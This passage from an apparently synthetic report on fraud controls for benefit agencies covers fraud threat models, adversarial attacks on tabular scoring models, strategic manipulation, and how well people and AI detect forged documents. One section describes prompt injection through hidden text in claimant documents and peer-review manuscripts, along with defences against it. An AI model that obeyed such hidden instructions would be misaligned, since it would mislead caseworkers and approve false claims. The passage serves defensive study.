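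This evidence is limited because Yorke tested one task and one model, no reviewers took part, and nobody was trying to deceive the software. Some of the spread may also come from how the program extracted the score. When the model reasoned first, the program could take the score from a point before the final answer. But an agency could make the same mistake while its policy still required uncertain cases to go to a person. The threat model should therefore record what share of cases the routing rule actually sends to review, and the team should measure that share again whenever the set-up changes.

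### An invented housing benefit

Suppose a city pays housing benefit to 50,000 tenants. They apply online or through an advice agency, and the landlord confirms the tenancy and the rent. Software compares incomes with tax records and pays most claims automatically. It refers a claim to an officer if the risk score is high or the rent is above a set level, and a single officer can clear it.

To rank the gaps by money lost, the *Fraud Control Testing Framework* suggests multiplying the probable frequency of a fraud by its impact. The formula from the first section gives the frequency. If 2,000 tenants a year hide a partner, and officers review 20% of those claims and catch half of what they review, then 2,000 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 1,800 false claims get through. At £3,000 each, the city loses £5.4 million. This loss and the others in the table are invented guesses.

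| Gap | Likely attacker | Yearly loss | Harm to claimants | Evidence that someone is using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record shows who lives with the tenant | Single claimant | £5.4m | Low | Interviews with a random sample of paid tenants reveal undeclared partners |
| Nobody reviews low-scoring claims with rents just below the set level | Organised group | £1.9m | Low, though new checks could delay honest tenants | Claims cluster below the level, and the cluster moves when the level does |
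| Only the landlord confirms that a tenancy exists | Service provider (landlord) | £1.7m | Medium: a real tenant at the address may face refusal | Property records name another owner, or unrelated households claim for one flat |
| The advice agency applies without the city contacting the tenant | Broker (advice agency) | £0.6m | High: people may face repayment demands for claims they never made | People who receive an award letter say they never applied |
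| One officer can clear a referred claim alone | Insider | £0.2m | Medium, if the officer demands money from applicants | One officer clears far more claims than colleagues with similar cases |

Hidden partners rank first by loss, but the advice agency ranks first by harm, at about a ninth of the cost. Combining the two columns into one score would require putting a price on a wrongful repayment demand, and whoever approves the ranking would not see that choice. This kind of harm does happen in practice. Between January and August 2024, CMS received about 275,000 complaints from people who were enrolled in a health plan, or switched to another, without their consent. According to GAO, such people can lose access to their doctors, pay more for care, or have to repay a subsidy.

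Each sign in the last column can have an innocent cause. Rents may cluster below the set level because landlords like round numbers, so the city should compare them with rents that tenants pay without the benefit. The city will also find some of the evidence only if it looks for it. If award letters go to the advice agency instead of the tenant, tenants who never applied won't know to write back and say so.

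The rows also interact. An officer who tells a group which rents avoid review makes the second gap worse, and the £0.2 million in the last row does not include the resulting loss. The team should go through the table again and ask what any two of the attackers could do together.

### How threat models go wrong

A team that starts its threat model with the software may never consider the rest of the decision process. NIST's terms describe attacks on models and their data, so a team using only those terms would have had no reason to ask who wrote the notes supporting a bill to a Minnesota housing program.

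Agencies can also limit a threat model to their own organisation. When CMS assessed the fraud risks of the health insurance subsidy in 2018, it listed 27 risks but did not specifically identify any from state-run marketplaces, according to preliminary findings from GAO. Those marketplaces served nearly a quarter of subsidy recipients and had some freedom in how they checked eligibility.

The same assessment rated forged documents as a low-likelihood risk, which CMS defined as very rare or never reported, but it also noted that GAO's undercover testers had shown the risk was real. Document review is easy to count as a control, but that label may hide what actually happens during the review. In one of GAO's 2024 tests, the marketplace told a fictitious applicant that it had confirmed their income from documents they had submitted, although GAO had submitted none.

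The *Fraud Control Testing Framework* warns that organisations are often overconfident in their controls, and that interviews and walk-throughs can give false assurance. A threat model that lists human review as a control should therefore state its measured catch rate or mark it "untested".

By late 2025 CMS had not updated its 2018 assessment, although it told GAO it would do so by the end of that year. In the meantime, the estimated yearly cost of the subsidy had grown from $53 billion to nearly $124 billion. CMS had added some controls and paused others. For the 2021 to 2024 plan years, for instance, it did not act on tax data about people who had failed to reconcile earlier subsidies.

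Experts whom GAO consulted suggest updating a fraud risk assessment every one to five years. Five years seems too long for a process that uses a scoring model, since a supplier can change the set-up in an afternoon, and Yorke's results suggest that such a change can alter which cases people see. The team should reopen the threat model whenever the agency adds a way to apply, changes the routing rule or the model behind it, or switches off a control.

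## Making the scoring model harder to mislead

If an attacker can lower the score of a false claim, a reviewer may never open it. An agency can reduce this risk by choosing which fields the model uses and how to train it on them. Most of the research uses card payments and loan applications, which, like benefit claims, reach the model as records with separate fields, such as an amount, a date or a type of account.

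### Why "too small to notice" fits records badly

Much of the research on adversarial examples began with images. An attacker changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, but the model's output changes. Researchers therefore limit the size of the change, usually as a mathematical distance, and count only attacks that stay within that limit.

Records have no natural threshold at which a change becomes noticeable. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give the example of a $200 payment from an Android phone. Nobody can say whether a change to $201 is noticeable, and the question makes even less sense for a change from Android to iPhone. Similarly, a reviewer who reads "France" as the billing country when the honest answer was "Belgium" has no original to compare it with. Noticeability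 may also not matter, since a fraudster who gets $2,000 approved instead of $200 profits from a large change.

In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) try to measure how noticeable alterations to a record are by scoring how few fields changed and how ordinary the new values look, though they acknowledge that people can easily spot changes to values. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) report that attackers can alter fraud records in ways that operators are less likely to notice.

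### What a change costs and what a claim is worth

Kireev and colleagues use money instead of distance, considering what a change costs the attacker and what a successful claim is worth. Let *x* be the original false record, *x′* an altered version of it, and *c*(*x*, *x′*) the cost of the alteration, which is the sum of the costs of changing each field.

A cost-bounded attacker has the same budget, *ε*, for every record. This attacker will use any possible *x′* that the model wrongly accepts, as long as

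*c*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *ε*

A utility-bounded attacker cares about profit. If the claim pays *g*(*x*), this attacker goes ahead only when

*g*(*x*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*) ≥ *τ*

where *τ* is the smallest profit that makes the attempt worthwhile. The attacker's budget is then *g*(*x*) − *τ*, so it rises with the value of the claim.

Suppose a $14 change gets a false claim accepted. The attacker makes $253 on a $267 claim and loses $4 on a $10 claim. A utility-bounded attacker who will accept any profit (*τ* = 0) submits only the $267 claim. A cost-bounded attacker with $14 to spend on each record submits both, and one with $13 submits neither. The utility-bounded attacker seems much closer to someone who commits fraud for a living.

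The risk of getting caught also lowers the expected gain. If a caught attacker loses only the $14, reviewers would have to stop about 95% of these $267 claims to make them unprofitable. With an additional $500 penalty, stopping 33% would be enough. But an organised group can spread its costs. If a $14 purchase works for ten claims, it costs $1.40 per claim, and even the $10 claim becomes profitable. An agency that adds up costs one claim at a time will underestimate such a group's profit.

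The agency doesn't need to know exactly what a change costs an attacker, only a figure that the true cost is unlikely to fall below. A model that withstands attackers who pay $14 for a change should also withstand those who pay $50. If the agency assumes $50 and the true cost is $14, it will think the model is safer than it is.

### Relying on fields that are hard to fake

The simplest defence is to remove the fields that an attacker can easily change, or give them less weight. The threat model should already record who supplies each field and who can alter it. For example, designers may keep income from tax records but have to drop the type of phone used to apply.

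Kireev and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when it can't use any of the fields they assumed an attacker could change. They blanked out those fields in three public datasets: about 3,400 Twitter accounts, some of them run by bots; about 600,000 online payments (IEEE-CIS); and about 300,000 home-loan applications.

| Dataset | Accuracy with all fields | Accuracy without changeable fields | Accuracy of guessing |
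|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Online payments | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

Removing the fields an attacker could change barely reduced the model's performance on the Twitter accounts, and nothing more elaborate was worth trying. For the home loans, the attacker could change 28 of the 33 fields, and the model without them was not much better than chance.

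A model is easier to mislead when it depends on fields that an attacker can change. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the same online payments and on loans from the company Lending Club, where the model predicts default. A simulated attacker who could edit any field changed the model's answer on an average of 94 valid payment records. That average fell to 4 when the attacker could not edit fields that the institution controls.

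On the loans, the same restriction gave no protection. The number of valid records that misled the model rose from 2,071 to 2,832. The attacker changed about as many of the model's answers as before, but every altered record was now valid, while about a quarter had previously broken some rule of the data. Changing the fields a borrower fills in, such as income and the purpose of the loan, was enough to mislead the model.

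### Training on altered claims

If the model can't do without a changeable field, the data team can train it on claims that attackers might plausibly submit. This is called adversarial training, and it usually goes as follows:

1. Train a model on past claims whose outcomes are known.
2. Take false claims that the model detects, and search for affordable alterations that lower their scores.
3. Add the altered claims to the training data, still labelled as false.
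4. Update the model and search again, because the new model may have different weaknesses.
5. Measure the result on claims kept out of training, both altered and unaltered.

In mathematical terms, the team chooses the model's settings, *θ*, to make the worst error an attacker can afford as small as possible:

min over *θ* of [ max over *x′* with *c*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *ε*(*x*) of *ℓ*(*f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x′*), *y*) ]

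Here *f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x′*) is the model's score for the altered record, *y* is the right answer and *ℓ* measures the error. The budget *ε*(*x*) is the same for every record if the team expects a cost-bounded attacker. For a utility-bounded attacker, it is *g*(*x*) − *τ*, or zero if that difference is negative.

The choice of budget matters a lot. If the budget is $30 for every claim, training protects the $10 claim against $14 changes that nobody would pay for, but leaves the $267 claim open to a $100 change that would still be very profitable.

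Kireev and colleagues found that, before any defence, nearly all attacks on a neural network that scored the online payments succeeded, with an average profit of $125. Training with a fixed budget worked against attackers who kept to that budget, but on the home loans it did little against attackers who wanted profit, and some settings increased their profit. Training that took account of each claim's value worked better against profit-seeking attackers and about as well against those with a fixed budget. Even a lenient version, meant to stop only attacks that would earn $1 million or more, cut the attackers' success rate on the home loans by 40% without reducing accuracy.

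Stronger protection was not always worth the loss of accuracy. On the online payments, training against a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that removing the changeable fields would have been better. Any agency can use this comparison to test a defence. Removing a field gives complete protection against changes to it, so a more complicated defence is worth having only if it is more accurate.

These results depend on guesses about what each change costs an attacker, from 10 cents for a different type of device to $20 for a different type of card. Kireev and colleagues call this dependence on the defender's estimates their main limitation. They also assumed in most tests that an attacker couldn't change the amount at stake. When they dropped that assumption, training still helped, but stricter training no longer reliably reduced successful attacks. Benefit claimants often influence the amount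 through the rent or income they report, so this exception may matter more to a benefit agency than the main result.

Zeng and colleagues also found that adversarial training was the strongest defence for a neural network on three of their four datasets. They compared it with clipping, a simple form of input validation that moves extreme values back into the usual range. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how well a model ranks bad records above good ones.

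| Dataset | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Lending Club loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

About 20% of the loans were bad, so a random ranking would score roughly 0.20. The attacked model without a defence scored below that, and clipping made no difference. Clipping can remove an implausible income, but an attacker has no reason to enter one. Adversarial training did not improve results on the fourth dataset, which contained anonymised card payments.

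A mathematical proof that no change within an attacker's means can alter the model's output would be better than any of these tests. Methods for producing such proofs exist, but they often scale poorly to records with many fields of different kinds, according to *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025).

### Carrying a change through the computed fields

Fraud models usually combine submitted fields with computed ones, such as the number of payments on a card in the past 24 hours. An attacker can't edit that number but can affect it, for instance by waiting a day. A test that changes the number directly may describe a payment history that could never have happened. If the test changes the payment time without updating the number, the two will no longer match.

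*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that changes only the values a fraudster controls, then updates every value that depends on them. The method comes from Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. In one example, a card has spent 1,200 in the past hour, including a current payment of 100. If the payment drops to 50, the hourly total must become 1,150. Changing the payment's time is harder to handle because different earlier payments then fall within the hour, so the method estimates some of the new totals instead of recalculating them.

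A benefit agency would need the same step even for an address. The suspicious claim in the pandemic unemployment audit shared its address with 90 other claims. A test that gave it a new address but kept the count of 90 would make the claim look easier to catch than it would be.

Feedzai's test used real card data, which is unusual. Melo and colleagues started with about 180 million transactions from a payment network and kept the roughly 34 million made online. They interviewed fraud experts to set the cost of each kind of alteration. They trained on ten weeks of data and tested on a later six weeks. The ordinary model found 58% of fraud while wrongly flagging 1% of honest payments.

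Adversarial training prevented performance drops of about 30% under moderate attacks. Under the most aggressive attacks, the ordinary model did no better than random guessing. With no attack, the adversarially trained models performed 4% to 7% worse than the ordinary one. These results cover only settings that flag at most 1% of honest payments, which is a sensible limit because reviewers couldn't handle many more false alarms.

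Whether this loss of performance is worth accepting depends on how many fraudsters adapt. Suppose, as a rough guide, that the trained model always performs 7% worse, while the ordinary model performs 30% worse but only on fraud that attackers have altered. Training is then worthwhile if altered fraud makes up more than about 23% of the total, or 13% if the trained model performs only 4% worse. Such a share seems plausible for stolen cards, since fraudsters already make some of the alterations in the test, such as switching to another card. There appears to be no public estimate for benefit claims. An agency with no sign that attackers adapt to its model should probably begin with the choice of fields, which is cheaper and easier to explain.

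### Showing reviewers the fields that decide a case

*Detecting Potential Local Adversarial Examples for Human-Interpretable Defense* (Renard, Laugel and colleagues, 2018) proposes a defence that includes a human reviewer. For each application, software looks for similar applications that would get the opposite decision and identifies the fields that make the difference. The reviewer can then ask for proof of those fields. If the decision depends only on income, the applicant has to prove only income, which helps honest applicants.

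The proposal, from the insurer AXA and Sorbonne University, includes one example that uses public German credit data. The researchers changed an applicant's age from 47 to 46, and the model switched from refusal to acceptance. Their method ranked age third, with a weight of 0.10, behind the amount of credit (0.43) and the applicant's credit history (0.28). They argue that an expert would check age first because it is the first field on the list that an applicant could easily falsify. The ranking doesn't measure how easy a field is to falsify, so the expert has to judge that. A reviewer who asked for proof of only the top field would have missed a false age. It would make sense to use both the ranking and the expert's judgement, and begin with decisive fields that are easy to fake.

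Renard and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and didn't test it with reviewers, so it doesn't show whether such explanations help people catch false claims. The proposal also conflicts with DWP's practice of hiding the score from caseworkers, because a list of decisive fields would reveal much of what that practice is meant to conceal.

An agency could avoid this by having software request the proof before any caseworker opens the file. It could then also request proof for low-scoring claims that would otherwise go straight to payment. An attacker might forge the proof, and if a language model reads it, the attacker could try to mislead that model too.

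### People who change in order to qualify

People can respond to a scoring rule without lying. Research on strategic classification studies how people change what they do when they know, or guess, how a decision-maker will judge them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces the problem with school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might use the number of books to choose its pupils. Parents who learn of this can fill the attic with books that nobody reads. They have broken no rule, but the number of books is no longer much use for choosing pupils.

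Hardt and colleagues describe this as a game with two players. The Jury publishes a rule, *f*. The Contestant, whose true circumstances are *x*, sees the rule and may move to new circumstances, Δ(*x*), at a cost. The Contestant wants the best result after subtracting that cost:

*f*(Δ(*x*)) − *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*))

The Jury wants to judge people correctly by their original circumstances, so it tries to maximise the probability that *h*(*x*) = *f*(Δ(*x*)), where *h*(*x*) is the right answer.

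Because the Jury moves first, it can allow for how people will respond. Suppose the school wants families with more than 100 books, a place is worth £200 to any family, and a book costs £5. A family will buy up to 39 books to get in, since a fortieth would use up the whole benefit. If the school sets the bar at 140 books, a family with 101 buys 39 and gets in, while a family with 100 would need 40 and so buys none, and the school admits exactly the families it wanted.

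Honest families pay for this accuracy. Every family with 101 to 139 books has to spend up to £195 for a place it already deserved, and a family without the money loses the place. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) cites earlier research showing that rules that resist manipulation can burden people unequally. In a benefit programme, the families least able to meet a higher threshold may be those who most need the money.

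Hardt and colleagues proved that a computer can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule for some kinds of cost, including the books example. For costs in general, even finding a good approximation is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard model even when spammers adapted only a little.

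*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) says the classical theory's assumption that every response to a scoring model is manipulation is often too restrictive. A borrower who pays off debts to raise a credit score also becomes a safer borrower. Similarly, a claimant who really moves to a cheaper flat to meet a rent limit makes a true claim. A fraud model given only the new rent can't distinguish this claimant from one who invented the figure.

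### Published rules, secret rules and checks

The best evidence on how people respond comes from a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built an app that recorded how people used their phones and offered them rewards if a scoring rule classified them as, for example, high earners. Before offering these rewards, the researchers paid people to change particular habits to measure how hard each one was to change. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier to change than calls.

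They then built a rule that accounted for the effort it takes people to change their behaviour. When participants could see how the rules worked, standard models lost 23% of their performance on average, while the new rule lost about 8%. Participants weren't forging anything, so the experiment measured the effort needed to change one's behaviour, which may be much greater than the effort needed to lie about it on a form.

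The usual alternative is to keep the rule secret, but secrecy is hard to maintain. Colombia used a poverty score from 0 to 100 to decide who could have subsidised health insurance, and urban families qualified with 47 or less. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined records covering about 18 million people. Local officials learned the formula some time after July 1997, and a sharp jump then appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at 47.

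Recalculating the scores would not have exposed the manipulation, because someone had changed the families' recorded answers and in most cases the recorded score matched them. Camacho and Conover focus on local politicians, and the jump was larger where mayoral elections were closer, though there were also stories of households hiding their possessions. According to Björkegren and colleagues, the manipulation corresponded to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

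*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) notes that people also try to adapt to rules they haven't seen. They may do it badly, since *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites recent evidence that people's manipulation differs considerably from the perfectly calculated response in the theory. An agency should therefore measure how claimants behave before relying on a predicted response, and expect at least some insiders to know the rule.

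A field that is easy to fake may still be worth keeping if the agency can verify it. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives an example of a loan applicant who falls short of the required score. The applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or lie about assets at a cost of 0.2. Getting caught instead of accepted makes the applicant worse off by 2. If the lender detects 5% of such lies, the expected cost of lying is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant lies. If the lender detects 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

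A 20% checking rate would be enough, because lying and honest improvement then both cost 0.6. Checking more than that deters nobody else in the example, but it costs money and produces more false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also show that a lender who doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer harsh penalties and few checks, while someone concerned with everyone's welfare will prefer lighter penalties and more checks. The result is theoretical and assumes that applicants know their chance of getting caught, but it is a good reason for a benefit agency not to make up for weak checking with heavier penalties.

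### From public datasets to live systems

A laboratory test can make a model look much safer or much weaker than it is. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) describes an unconstrained attack that put values as high as 247,739 into a field meant for a short list of categories. A live system would normally reject such a record before scoring it, so counting it as a successful attack exaggerates the danger.

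Removing the impossible records afterwards causes the opposite error. When Zeng and colleagues did this with the Lending Club loans, fewer than four successful attacks remained on average. When they made the simulated attacker obey the rules of the data from the start, there were 2,832. The testing method also changed which model looked best. On the online payments, a neural network ranked first of three models before the impossible records were removed and last afterwards. An agency that compares suppliers on "robustness" should therefore ask how each one tested.

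Two of the studies produced very different results on the same online payments. The attackers simulated by Kireev and colleagues could change only three fields but misled a neural network almost every time, while those in Zeng and colleagues' *FraudBench* nearly always failed once they could no longer change the institution's fields. The models and fields differed, but the limits on the attackers may explain much of the gap. *FraudBench* limits the size of a change by mathematical distance, so switching card types counts as a very large change even if it costs only $20. Zeng and colleagues say that future tests should use the attacker's costs.

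Live systems are usually harder to attack than laboratory models. Cartella and colleagues succeeded with every fraudulent transaction they tried in the laboratory, but with only 13.6% against a production system whose design they treated as unknown. They also assumed that the attacker had the training data. Many tests give the attacker unlimited attempts and a score after each one, whereas a benefit claimant usually gets a slow yes or no. Still, a success rate of 13.6%, or about one in seven, could be profitable for a group that can tolerate about six refused claims for each success.

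None of these robustness tests used benefit claims. *FraudBench* also treats its data as fixed, although real fraud changes over time, and even Feedzai's test relied on simulated alterations. Melo and colleagues suggest a more convincing experiment, in which researchers train a model on data from before a known change in attackers' behaviour, then test it on the attacks that followed. A benefit agency with good records of a past fraud wave could do this without inventing any attacks, but the test would cover only the fraud it had discovered.

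## Checking documents and records the claimant supplies

A scoring model that resists altered fields still depends on the source of those fields. When data matching cannot confirm an income or an address, an agency usually asks the claimant for a document, such as a payslip or a bank statement, and a person or a program decides whether to believe it. A forged document may look genuine to both. A document may also contain text that software reads but a person cannot see. Other claims look normal individually and look false only when someone compares them.

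### Recognising a forgery

Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to an agency's daily work, reported in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* They started with 47 genuine bank statements, payslips, tax forms and similar documents belonging to one of the researchers. AI coding agents replaced the name, address and identifying numbers to create files for three invented loan applicants, but left every amount, date and balance unchanged. Three people who had worked as underwriters or loan processors each reviewed one applicant's file. The researchers asked them to note any problems, including doubts about authenticity, but did not tell them the documents had been altered.

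The reviewers passed 115 of the 132 documents they judged. They raised a concern about an edited detail in only 14 cases (10.6%). All 14 involved mismatched identifying numbers, such as an account number that differed between two parts of one statement. Nobody recognised a forgery by its appearance. Reviewers thought some savings statements looked cropped or edited, but the genuine statements looked the same.

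The reviewers did best when a document contradicted itself, raising 9 valid concerns about 23 such documents. They raised 5 about the 78 documents that contradicted only another document in the same file, and none about the 31 without a contradiction. The editing process had produced these contradictions by accident, and the researchers knowingly left them in. A more consistent forgery would have removed every clue the reviewers used, though they might have found others.

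The 10.6% figure is not a safe estimate of any real agency's catch rate. It comes from three freelancers who earned $25 or $30 each for a task advertised as taking one to three hours. Even three hours allows only about four minutes per document. Every document was a forgery, so the experiment could not measure how often the same people would have accused an honest applicant. The study also comes from Scam.ai, which develops software for detecting forged documents. The pattern is more convincing than the percentage because the researchers could compare each stated concern with the genuine original.

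People seem to do better with receipts that an AI model has generated from scratch. In *GPT4o-Receipt*, which shares a lead researcher with the loan experiment, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) showed 935 such receipts and 300 real ones to 30 people, who rated each from 1 to 5 on how realistic it looked. If a rating of 3 or less counts as calling a receipt fake, they caught about three quarters of the fakes. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, caught nearly all of them.

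Zhang and colleagues attribute Claude's lead over people to arithmetic, but arithmetic explains only about half of it. The image generator drew plausible prices without adding them up, so the items often didn't match the subtotal. It isn't surprising that people missed this, because they spent a median of 14 seconds on each receipt and had been asked to judge only its appearance. On a combined accuracy score from 0 to 1, Claude got 0.975 and the people 0.852. The researchers estimate that Claude would still have scored 0.918 without the arithmetic, because it also detected oddities such as implausible addresses. Ordinary software can add up a receipt once it has extracted the prices, so an agency should do this anyway, at least until image generators produce receipts that add up.

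Photographs of damaged goods and other evidence are harder to check. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 members of the public 20 photographs each, half of them AI-generated, and warned them that some might be fake. Participants missed 34.6% of the fakes and rejected 35.8% of the real photographs. They caught 48.5% of the images from the most convincing generator. The fastest fifth of answers were right 72.0% of the time and the slowest fifth 60.6%, probably because people spent longer on the difficult images.

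Four AI models made the opposite mistake, accepting every real photograph but catching an average of only 5.9% of the fakes from that generator. The models tended to fail on the same images, while people failed on different ones. Adding a second model to check the first may therefore help an agency less than adding a person.

Software built to detect AI-generated images also has trouble with documents. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, used AI models to regenerate 545 photographs of documents and the same number of other photographs, then set six detectors to accept 95% of the real images. The best detector caught 72.7% of the fakes among ordinary photographs but only 59.4% among documents. Blank paper contains fewer traces of the generator than dense text does, and many detectors examine only the centre of an image, so they may miss the parts of the page with the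 most traces.

| Study | Who or what judged | Material | Fakes caught | Genuine items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Three loan reviewers | Edited financial documents | 10.6% | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30 people | Receipts | 77.0% | 12.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Receipts | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| Tan and colleagues | Members of the public | Receipts | 70.9% | 51.3% |
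| Tan and colleagues | Four AI models, on average | All evidence photographs | 44.1% | 0% |
| Fu and colleagues | Best of six detectors | Photographed documents | 59.4% | 5% (set in advance) |

The last column matters because most claimants are honest. Suppose 100 of 10,000 receipts are fake. At the rates in the table, Claude would flag 97 fakes and 693 genuine receipts, so only about one flag in eight would be right. The members of the public would flag 71 fakes and about 5,080 genuine receipts. They would probably become less suspicious if fakes were rare, but then they would miss more of them. An odd-looking document is therefore a good reason to check further but not enough reason to refuse a claim.

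Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, found that public image models imitated the general look of identity documents but not their structure or forensic features. This is less reassuring for payslips and receipts, which have few security features to imitate. An accountant quoted by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, had "yet to see an AI-generated receipt that would genuinely fool me", but any receipt that had fooled the accountant would have gone unnoticed. Newer tools can also alter a small part of a genuine document, such as the total or the date. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can't Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes a test of more than 3,000 documents altered in this way with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, in which people correctly identified the fakes 50.1% of the time.

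### Asking the source

A forger controls how a payslip looks but usually not what the employer's payroll or the tax authority's records contain. An agency can therefore learn more by getting the record directly from the issuer or asking the issuer to confirm it. The agency has to find the contact details itself, because the telephone number on a forged letter may belong to the forger. Comparing a claimant's documents with one another can expose a careless forgery, as it did in the loan experiment, but it is not an independent check.

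An issuer can confirm that a document is authentic even when its contents are false. The Minnesota client notes did come from the housing providers, but the providers had invented the work described in them. In such a case, the agency needs to ask someone who gains nothing from the claim, or at least someone other than the provider, such as the client.

The American health insurance marketplace asks for documents only when official records don't confirm an application. This saves honest applicants a lot of paperwork, but people whom the records can't confirm are checked by the documents they supply, which is the weaker check. GAO's fictitious applicants were in this group, as are many real people.

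Someone who works irregular hours for several employers may have a true income that matches no record, since last year's tax return is a poor guide to this year's earnings. A cash employer may refuse to confirm anything, and a former employer may have closed. GAO notes that single Americans under 65 with incomes below $14,600 generally don't have to file a tax return, although those who receive the health subsidy do. Some noncitizens can also qualify for marketplace cover without a Social Security number. An agency that refuses everyone whose details no source can confirm will refuse many of the people its programme is meant to help.

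Official records can also be wrong. CMS stopped checking applicants against prison records because it found so many false matches and had no ready source for follow-up checks. It now accepts applicants' own statements about whether they are in prison. But ignoring prison records can also be expensive, as California's unemployment fraud showed. It is better to use a match to decide whom to ask, and to have a way to settle the question before anyone loses a benefit.

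Agencies should also treat a missing record differently from one that contradicts the claimant. If the tax authority reports a salary that the claimant denied having, the claimant needs to explain the discrepancy. If the tax authority has no record, the agency can ask for several less conclusive pieces of evidence, such as payments confirmed by the bank, a customer's account of the work, or an interview. Each takes staff time, but a forger would have to falsify more than one.

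### Text that only the software reads

A digital document may contain data that the page on the screen doesn't show, such as a separate layer of text or bookmarks, and software that extracts text may pick this up. Hidden text may include instructions to a language model that summarises the document or recommends a decision, which is a form of prompt injection. A caseworker who reads only the summary has no reason to suspect it.

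Some researchers have already hidden instructions to language models in their manuscripts. Journals and conferences ask other researchers to review papers before publication, and some reviewers use language models to help. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that in July 2025, 18 manuscripts on a public website for research papers contained such instructions. They ranged from simple commands to write a positive review to detailed frameworks for evaluating the paper. A search that month found none in published, peer-reviewed papers, but authors could have removed the instructions before publication.

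The effectiveness of these instructions is less clear. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested similar ones on two papers that a conference had rejected. The model mentioned weaknesses despite an instruction not to, and it gave a positive review even without an instruction to do so. Two papers are too few to settle this. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper about peer review, cites other experiments in which carefully written hidden prompts reliably changed the tone of reviews. An agency should therefore assume that some attempts will work, even if crude ones often fail.

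The benefit and insurance frauds described earlier relied on false statements, forged notes and missing checks, not on hidden text. But a claimant who uploads a letter for software to summarise could hide text in it, much as an author could in a paper that goes to a language model, and the claimant may have more money at stake.

The most direct defence is to let the software read only what a reviewer would see. The agency converts each page to an image and extracts the text from that image, which leaves out anything stored elsewhere in the file. The agency should still keep the original file, because hidden data can expose a forger. In the loan experiment, the real holder's name remained in the bookmarks of some payslips, though no reviewer mentioned it. Converting pages to images doesn't remove visible text that a person could easily overlook.

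The agency can also extract the text twice, once from the file and once from the image, and compare the results. *ChatGPT* describes a similar defence, which treats any mismatch as a sign of hidden content and has a separate detector examine it. Many mismatches will be innocent. A scanned letter may include a text layer full of recognition errors, and some files contain descriptions for screen readers. The agency should send any document with a mismatch to a person and show them both versions.

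The software should treat whatever it extracts as data and never as instructions. For a payslip, it might fill in the employer, the date and the net pay, and reject anything that doesn't fit those fields. Telling a language model to ignore instructions in a document may help, but the model could still follow them. Limiting what the model can do is safer. If it can only fill in three fields, hidden text cannot make it approve a claim, although it might still cause it to enter the wrong pay.

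No document supplied by the claimant should settle a decision alone. If a single payslip can turn a refusal into a payment, an attacker only has to mislead the software once. If payment also depends on a record that the claimant didn't supply, a wrong figure from the payslip will conflict with that record. The caseworker who resolves the conflict should look at the payslip itself, not just the software's summary.

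### Claims that look false only together

GAO searched the marketplace's records for Social Security numbers with more than a year of subsidised health cover in a single year, which should not happen if each number belongs to one person. In 2023, over 29,000 numbers had more than 365 days of cover. The most heavily used number appeared on more than 125 policies, with over 26,000 days of cover, or about 71 years. In 2024, a leap year, nearly 66,000 numbers had more than 366 days. These figures are preliminary, and the numbers over the limit were only 0.21% of all those used for subsidised cover in 2023 and 0.37% in 2024.

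A reviewer who opened one of those 125 policies might have found nothing wrong with it. The problem is visible only across policies, so the agency's software has to compare them and show the reviewer the related cases.

The marketplace deliberately allows people to enrol with a number that is already in use. CMS officials told GAO that this keeps the number's real holder from losing access to insurance because of a thief or someone else's typing error. This justifies accepting a second application, but it doesn't explain why more than a hundred policies would remain under one number. The officials said that software separates individuals and removes duplicates every month, and that people whose details don't match the number's official record are supposed to be required to send documents. GAO's results suggest that this process doesn't always work.

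A typing error could easily put two people under one number, but it is a poor explanation for 125 policies. Even if the number was stolen, one policy might belong to its real holder, and cancelling all of them would punish that victim along with the thieves.

GAO's test also misses some misuse. If two people each have five months of coverage under one number, the total is only about 300 days, which is below the limit. A thief who uses the number of someone without marketplace coverage also stays below the limit. An attacker who knows about the test can use each number less often, but then needs more stolen numbers, which makes the fraud more expensive.

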